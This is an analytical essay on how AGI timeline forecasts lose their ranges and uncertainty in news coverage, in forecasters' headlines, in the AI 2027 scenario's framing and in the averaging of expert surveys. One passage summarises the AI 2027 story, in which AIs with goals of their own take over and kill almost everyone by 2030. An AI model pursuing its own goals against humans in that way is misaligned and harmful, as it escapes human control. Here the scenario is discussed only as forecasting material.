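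If editors preferred early forecasts, they would also tend to print narrower ranges, even if they didn't care about precision. Suppose two forecasters each think their median wait could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A median of 5 years gives a range of about 2 to 15 years, and a median of 40 years gives a range of about 13 to 120. The first range is about an eighth as wide, although both forecasters are equally unsure in proportion to the wait.

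### Whom reporters quote

Journalists select again when they decide whom to quote. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities did, and most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology.

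The balance of voices in AI coverage varies. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from late 2020 to late 2022. The newspapers often let scientists as well as business figures speak for themselves, and journalists supplied much of the commentary.

Newspaper coverage of AI tends to be more optimistic when the only people quoted have a stake in the product. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The first group was also almost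 four times as likely to suggest that AI's future would be brighter than its present. This is a correlation, and reporters may look for outside critics when a product already seems troubled.

However, Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in newspaper coverage of AI. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and complaints that AI had disappointed were more common than grand promises. The term "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually drew criticism when it did. Their sample ended months before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how newspapers treat AGI forecasts today.

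Researchers disagree about the tone of AI coverage in general. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, concludes from a review of research that reporters often take claims about AI's future at face value. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper that found more criticism than complaints about hype would suggest. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract a lesson from each of several thousand AI stories from four regions, and found more lessons of caution in North America. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often than those on AI (about 41% against 33%), so the region's usual news style may explain much of the caution. Tone matters less for forecasts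 than it seems to, because a near date suits excited and alarmed stories equally well.

If company leaders expect AGI sooner than most people do, quoting them so often will fill the news with early dates, though not necessarily precise ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects statements from several leaders, and most are imprecise. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 (2,000 days) or 2038 (5,000 days). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest to a single year when he said in 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030".

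### What happens to the range in a news story

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. In March 2025, a news agency story in Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The quotation is accurate but gives only the early end of his range, and readers who see only that will probably remember 2026 as his prediction. The omitted "much later" was not very informative, since it gave neither a date nor a probability. The story also contrasted company leaders' claims with the views of sceptical academics, so readers saw disagreement among experts, which Gustafson and Rice found to be the less welcome kind of uncertainty.

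Sceptical reporters also write about early forecasts. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) criticised technology leaders for repeatedly promising vast, imminent breakthroughs. The same criticism could hardly be made of people who predicted breakthroughs "some time this century". Anyone who measured a forecast's success by its press mentions would count this critical coverage as success.

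A news story can mention that a forecast is uncertain but omit its range. *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, in The Independent, covered the new model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025 and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. It quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and his remark that much remained uncertain, but gave no range. A reader could easily have taken "uncertain" to mean a year or two either way, when Kokotajlo's 80% interval covered more than two decades.

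The Independent also reported a delay of about three years. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that the two figures weren't comparable, because the old one was a mode and the new one was the model's output with every input set to its median. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed the matching figures very prominently. A newspaper that made a similar error by printing Kokotajlo's mode one month and his median the next would have reported a two-year delay, even though he hadn't changed his mind.

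A number can also keep being reported after the forecast it came from has been revised. On 12 October 2026 a small website, Auton AI News, published Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), which stated that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January, though his median at the time was about 2030. By April the AI Futures Project had already reported that his median for automated coding had moved in the other direction, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

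Each of these stories can be checked against the forecast behind it, but they can't show how common the problem is. The content analyses counted sources, themes and tone. No study seems to have counted how often reports of AI forecasts include the forecast's range, or measured whether a narrow forecast gets more coverage or more readers than a wide one with the same median. News websites could test the effect on readership fairly easily, since many already show different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers.

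Like editors, forecasters sometimes shorten forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a blog post with the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid speed-up of AI progress driven by AI itself. In the text, they forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would "likely" arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The headline kept a little of the doubt, in "looks like", but left out the condition.

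## AI 2027: how a scenario came to be read as a dated prediction

Lifland and colleagues put 2027 in the title of their scenario in April 2025. Newspapers firmly linked the group to that year, then reported that it had backed away. Its members had never been confident of 2027, although the best known of them had at least once talked as if he were. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

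*AI 2027* (2025) tells the story of the next few years of AI as if it had already happened. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote it to make it more engaging.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that does nearly all of its programming by early 2027. China steals the model. OpenBrain's AI then takes over the company's research too, and within about a year it has built superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and gets its AI under control. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the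 authors wrote the second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

*AI 2027* stated in its first footnote that its authors' median date for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and that the story showed "something like our mode". Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

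A scenario can be the most likely single story and still run faster than its authors expect. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of three possible delays, each with a 30% chance of happening: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. A story made of the most likely events leaves out all three, because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The authors therefore expected at least one of these delays, but did not know which.

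### Why the story was set in 2027

According to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken "a pretty large amount of work". Kokotajlo's past forecasts support this account. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in which Lifland collected the two men's past statements, puts Kokotajlo's median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025 and at 2028 in February 2025, about two months before AI 2027 was published. Alexander had also written at the launch that they kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change", so Lifland didn't make up the explanation later to answer critics.

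The 2027 date was Kokotajlo's. When drafting began in January 2024, Lifland's own median was 2038. Lifland has said that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say seemed better than designing it by committee. He has also said that how well a 2027 date would spread was not an explicit consideration. He did give some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon, but that argument only supports choosing an early date and doesn't explain why the date should be precise.

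Some readers argued that setting the story in 2027 was misleading because the public would take the year in the title to be the year the authors expected. The authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, so these readers thought the story should have been set in 2029 or 2030. Lifland replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it.

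*AI 2027* acknowledged that its timeline may be too fast, but mainly in places that a casual reader wouldn't look. Max Harms, who admired the scenario, predicted in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people would look back on it as too fast. He wished the authors had warned of this more visibly than in places such as the first footnote. Critics who say the scenario invites readers to treat it as a dated prediction seem right about the title, which reached many people who never opened the website. Their complaint is weaker against the story itself, because a month-by-month story has to be set in some year.

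### What the public heard in 2025

A *New York Times* column from the week of the launch, also published in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), quotes Kokotajlo predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median was 2028, so he gave that outcome less than an even chance. The false precision came from the forecaster rather than from a reporter removing a range, though the quote was only one sentence from an interview and "or so" softened it a little.

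The column also gave his dates for four milestones. AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 if current trends held, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year, and a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028. General superintelligence would follow soon after. The columnist wrote that the authors expected AI to pass human level in "two to three years", which is fairly close to Kokotajlo's median but not to Lifland's. The columnist gave no medians, so readers couldn't tell that the authors disagreed by several years.

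Six weeks later, the *Times* published Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the scenario, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027, but the AIs don't effectively run everything until about 2030. The headline therefore assigned the later and more alarming milestone to 2027, the year in the scenario's title.

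The authors' bets were a better guide to their beliefs. Soon after the launch, they bet $100 at even odds that AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Those terms suit someone whose median is around 2028, since someone sure of 2027 could have offered much better odds.

### The delay reported in January 2026

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the improvements moved the group's median forecast for full coding automation later by three to five years, mainly because the group had modelled the automation of AI research better.

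The Guardian then reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the story, autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence was now expected in 2034. The headline was about human extinction, but the new model had no date for that, as the reporter noted further down. The Independent similarly described a revised "doom timeline" and noted that the update had no date for AI domination.

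The AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had implied it was once confident of 2027. This seems harsh on *The Guardian*, which mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The group had a stronger complaint that journalists had reported results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed the results for Lifland's inputs by default and labelled them as his. Lifland expected later dates than Kokotajlo did. The group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong. The group also made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

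How much Kokotajlo changed his mind depends on which dates are compared. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year had moved less, to around 2028 or 2029. The press compared the most likely year from the original scenario with a date calculated from someone else's inputs, which for coding gave a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s. The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the group had announced a shift of three to five years. Both papers also quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", from which an attentive reader could have worked out that 2027 was the wrong starting point.

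The figure of 2034 was more misleading. It was the model's date for superintelligence with each of Lifland's inputs set to its median, but his own median was about 2036. One possible reason for the gap is that median inputs don't always produce a median result. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, and adding the medians gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, so the median for the whole project is 11 years.

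Voss's October article also moved the 2034 figure to an easier milestone by giving it as Kokotajlo's median for AGI. It reported that Kokotajlo expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, though he had published a median of November 2027 for autonomous coding two months earlier.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

The group changed its milestones as well as its dates, so each forecast needs to name its milestone. The group's coding milestone is the automated coder, and AGI here means its Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The test for a superhuman AI researcher is the same as for the automated coder, but applied to research. To meet it, the AI must be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

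| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | "Likely" in 2027 |
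| 10 November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The November entries are probabilities, which the authors gave instead of medians, and they assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The August dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project also moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. It relied mainly on METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete, defined as the time the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, that second judgement alone moves the date by about six months, because getting from one year to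 three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings at four months each.

By August, Kokotajlo and Lifland differed more about the range than about the median. Lifland and colleagues gave 80% intervals for the arrival of the automated coder that ran from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland's interval was about 13 times as wide, though his median was only about two years later. Saying that the AI Futures Project "expects" a certain year obscures this disagreement among its members.

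### Checking the story against events

A detailed story is easier to check than a vague warning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with the pace in the story, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026, the overall figure for the numerical predictions was about 65%, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. With more data, they revised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August they estimated 70–90%.

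Individual predictions did much better or worse than that. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but AI company valuations reached $500 billion months later than in the story.

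The authors had also published a graph with an error that made their forecast look bolder than it was. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was at 66% of the pace shown by the graph's mistaken curve, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results by category, which was not the most flattering method, although it is tempting to be generous when grading one's own predictions. Averaging over all the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75%, or a median of 84%.

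At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. So even the February grade didn't imply that the scenario was decades too early. But the grade couldn't test the intelligence explosion, which wasn't due until 2027.

### The estimate that surprised the forecasters

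How much AI speeds up AI research was one of the measures behind schedule in February, but in November it appeared to be ahead. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. That is roughly the result if the causes multiply each other, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. They calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. This speed-up had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive from their model.

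They then made new forecasts. Most of the simple methods extended a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up grew more slowly in futures that met both conditions than in most of those kept earlier.

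Several methods agreed on roughly the same period, but most used evidence about the same few companies. Filtering the model also meant relying on futures that were very unlikely under the model itself. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would undermine their main conclusions. They couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, which is within METR's range, the same arithmetic attributes a speed-up of only about 1.2 times to AI.

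### Whether people moved too far

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also thought that many of these people should have changed their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting about their own progress. In his view, a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

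Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree less than it sounds. One side thinks the researcher milestone is slightly less likely than not to be reached in 2027, and the other thinks it is likely. If each side stated only the outcome it considers more likely, their forecasts would contradict each other.

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he changed his mind in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He argued that the findings concern the automation of AI research, not whether AI that is superhuman at research would quickly surpass experts at everything else. That second step might, for instance, depend on collecting data from other fields. People who doubted this step before METR's report had no new reason to believe in it.

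Tadepalli also questioned how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Companies can also speed up research by using more computing power to run more experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, twice the expected computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli argued that it would be odd for a company to find its researchers far more productive and not give them more computing power.

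Tadepalli also considered how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher said they would give up about 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best AI rather than an older model. On Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies that researchers work only about 1.3 times faster and that overall progress speeds up by 10–12%. He expected the true effect to be only slightly larger.

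The staff figures are the weakest part of the case for a large speed-up, and Tadepalli's comparison is a good reason to distrust them. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so rejecting them doesn't refute its estimate. The OpenAI answers also come from a different company and compare new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so they probably understate the total benefit. Tadepalli's point about the step from research to everything else is harder to answer with the evidence from November. It weakens the 35–65% figure for AGI more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

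### What the year did for the scenario

Within a few weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview. Lifland said the reaction was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

AI 2027 had advantages other than the date in its title. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute, and a forecast he wrote in 2021 had held up well. Alexander had a large following, and Lifland thought that Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. In one of the endings, nearly everyone dies. Nobody published the same story under a title without a year, so the case can't show how many readers the year attracted.

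There is better evidence that the title affected what people took from the story. Timelines got more attention than the authors had anticipated, and Lifland called the title "definitely a contributing factor". He was glad that many people had come to think AI could arrive quickly. But some had focused on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

*AI 2027* could have set its story in particular years without putting one in its title. Kokotajlo has written that his favourite names in an internal survey were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027", and that discussions had already convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". This is some evidence that the group cared about how memorable the title was, even if Lifland didn't explicitly consider it when they settled the date of the events. In hindsight, Kokotajlo thought that only his third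 choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, and even that came with a proposed web address ending in 2027. The group has since published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what it hopes governments will do.

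## What expert surveys found and what was reported

Reporters mixed up the dates of two individual forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Surveys combine the forecasts of hundreds or thousands of researchers, and the result often reaches the public as a single year. A common one is 2047, from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2024. ESPAI asks each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone, not a single date, so any narrowing to one year happens after the respondents have answered.

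Before ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The 2023 round was much larger. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They invited everyone from those venues whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and offered payment for taking part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. About 15% responded. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, so few can have dropped out because they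 disliked the questions.

### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues wrote two versions of each timing question and randomly assigned each respondent to one version for the whole survey. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years, or within 10, 20 and 40 years for the best-known question.

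Either version produces three points, each a year paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points. It starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%, and its height in any year is the chance the person gives that the milestone will have arrived by then. They then averaged the heights of all the curves, year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the curves of n respondents, the combined curve is

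F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date that people quote is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The curves belong to the gamma family, and two numbers determine the shape of each one. A curve of this kind usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, so it can differ from the answers the respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of a respondent who put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turned a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in 5,000. When Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass exactly through all three points, the combined curve barely moved, so these errors hardly affect the headline result.

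Averaging the years that people give doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents estimated how long it would take for machines to have a 90% chance of being better than people at every task, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

### How an average hides disagreement

Suppose that a survey has only three respondents, Anna, Ben and Carla. Anna thinks the milestone is close, Carla thinks it is very far away, and Ben is unsure. Their curves have these heights in three of the years:

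| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Carla | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 50% | 67% |

The headline would be that experts expect the milestone by 2050. Ben gives it even odds by then, but Anna is almost certain it will have arrived and Carla is almost certain it won't have. A different group, whose members each gave 37%, 50% and 67%, would produce exactly the same average, although they agree completely and are all very unsure. Readers couldn't tell which group they were looking at from the combined curve, let alone from the single year 2050.

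Taking the median height in each year, instead of the average, also gives 2050. But the combined curve is then the same as Ben's, which rises from 20% in 2035 to 90% in 2090. It suggests less uncertainty than the averaged curve, although the three people disagree as much as before.

Many of the real answers were about as far apart as Anna's and Carla's. Adamczewski found one large group of respondents whose curves put the chance of all occupations being automated by 2100 near zero, and another whose curves put it near 100%. The respondents don't seem to have realised how much they disagreed about AI's arrival. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

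### Every task and every occupation

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can do any task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them. The 1,714 people who got this question gave a combined 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

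Another 774 people were asked about the full automation of labor, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first, or earlier. It was 69 years later, and the gap was at least as large in the other rounds:

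| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, so a large change isn't surprising. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six venues instead of two, but those from the new venues held similar opinions, so the larger pool probably didn't cause the change. The date for occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. It is hard to believe researchers learned anything between 2016 and 2022 that justified moving the date 28 years later.

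Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produce such different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Some may have given the date when employers would replace their staff, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

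Another difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation by the original method, the combined chance for tasks reaches 80% in 2110, the year the chance for occupations reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to see a 37.5% chance of it stopping the milestone from arriving by then, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The typical AI researcher is probably not that pessimistic, though some are.

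The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents were randomly assigned one of two versions of the question about high-level machine intelligence. Those who gave years for set probabilities had a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040. For those who gave probabilities for set years, the combined forecast reached 50% only after 34 years, in about 2057. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and their combined estimate of 2047 falls between the two.

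The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis differ between the two versions of the question, so the curve fitting didn't create the gap. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. For the automation of all occupations, the median answer to the first version was 70 years for a 50% chance, while the median answer to the second was a 10% chance within 50 years.

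The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also includes a more indirect estimate, based on how far respondents thought their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation, which is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously. But an area such as computer vision could reach human level long before machines can do everything, and the calculation doesn't allow for changes of pace.

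### What modelling choices do to the headline

Adamczewski tried to summarize the same answers better. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he thought they were two ways of asking the same thing, and took the median of the curves instead of the average. His result is in the first row below. The other two rows are his recalculation by the original method, so the date for occupations is a little earlier than the published 2116.

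| What the curve combines | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Tasks only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The even-odds date moves from 2047 to 2073, although no respondent changed an answer. Almost all of the shift comes from including the occupations question, since Adamczewski's other changes have little effect on the even-odds date for either question alone.

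The switch from averages to medians mostly affects the width of the forecast. From the 20% date to the 80% date, the tasks-only row covers 79 years and the combined row covers 55. Merging two sets of answers that are decades apart therefore produced a narrower range, for much the same reason that Ben's curve suggested more confidence than the average of three. A reader who saw only the first row could think the experts were surer than the original paper suggested. Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over the probabilities or the years.

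He was much more confident about showing how far the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. These figures are a better guide to expert opinion than any of the dates in the table, though they take longer to explain.

Adamczewski urged people who need a short summary to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For an even simpler summary, he suggested saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is better than giving only "2073", but it drops the probabilities, so readers can't tell that the experts put a 40% chance on dates outside the range.

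Adamczewski argues for merging the questions because readers will remember only one number anyway, and will choose whichever suits them if they get two. That is realistic, but someone who hears only "2073" can't know that researchers gave very different answers when the wording changed. He acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable. That objection has merit, because a single date makes unstable opinion look settled.

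### A precise measure of opinion

The charts in both versions of *Thousands of AI Authors* have a thin shaded band around the combined curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how much the average would likely vary if Grace and colleagues had surveyed a different sample of similar researchers. A hurried reader could mistake it for a range that the experts are 95% sure contains the date.

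The width of such a band is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so a sample four times as large makes the band about half as wide, even if people disagree as much as before. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey. In the caption to their chart, Grace and colleagues warn that the band became thinner because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

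A large survey can therefore measure the average opinion very precisely while providing little information about the date. If 3,000 passengers on a stalled train each guessed when it would move again, their average guess might be known to within a minute and still be wrong by hours. AI researchers know more about their subject than passengers know about a broken engine, but surveying more of them reduces only the sampling error.

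Even as a measure of opinion, the average is less exact than the band suggests. AI Impacts found that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The band doesn't include this kind of error or the much larger effects of question wording.

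AI Impacts acknowledges that the experts' predictions vary so widely that the average individual prediction must be fairly inaccurate. The combined forecast could still be good, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But if most researchers make the same mistake, surveying more of them won't remove it.

### Which dates people repeated

Three news accounts of the 2023 survey presented the same curve in different ways. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gives the year without a probability. "Could" makes the headline hard to fault, but a reader might take 2047 to be the earliest plausible date, when the experts had given a 10% chance of arrival by 2027. PYMNTS also described the survey as released "this month" because a journal had just published the paper, in October 2025, but the experts had answered two years earlier. The forecast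 date had moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so their answers may well have been out of date when PYMNTS reported them.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* did better. Its headline includes the probability, and the article soon adds that the chance could reach 10% within three years. These two points show that the experts spread their probability over decades. This is close to what Adamczewski later recommended, but both points come from the question about tasks, and two points on a curve that combines the experts' forecasts don't show how much the experts disagree.

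TIME (2024) reported the 10% chance by 2027 and called it "a decade earlier" than in the previous survey. The 10% date had moved by only two years, from 2029. The 50% date had moved by more than a decade, so the writer may have combined the two. TIME also wrote that expectations had shifted for when AI might reach human-level intelligence "and replace every working individual". That sentence combines the two milestones whose dates were 69 years apart.

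The prominent dates in these three accounts all come from the question about tasks, as do most of the dates that scholars cite. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Seven articles are too few for a reliable percentage, but the imbalance is large.

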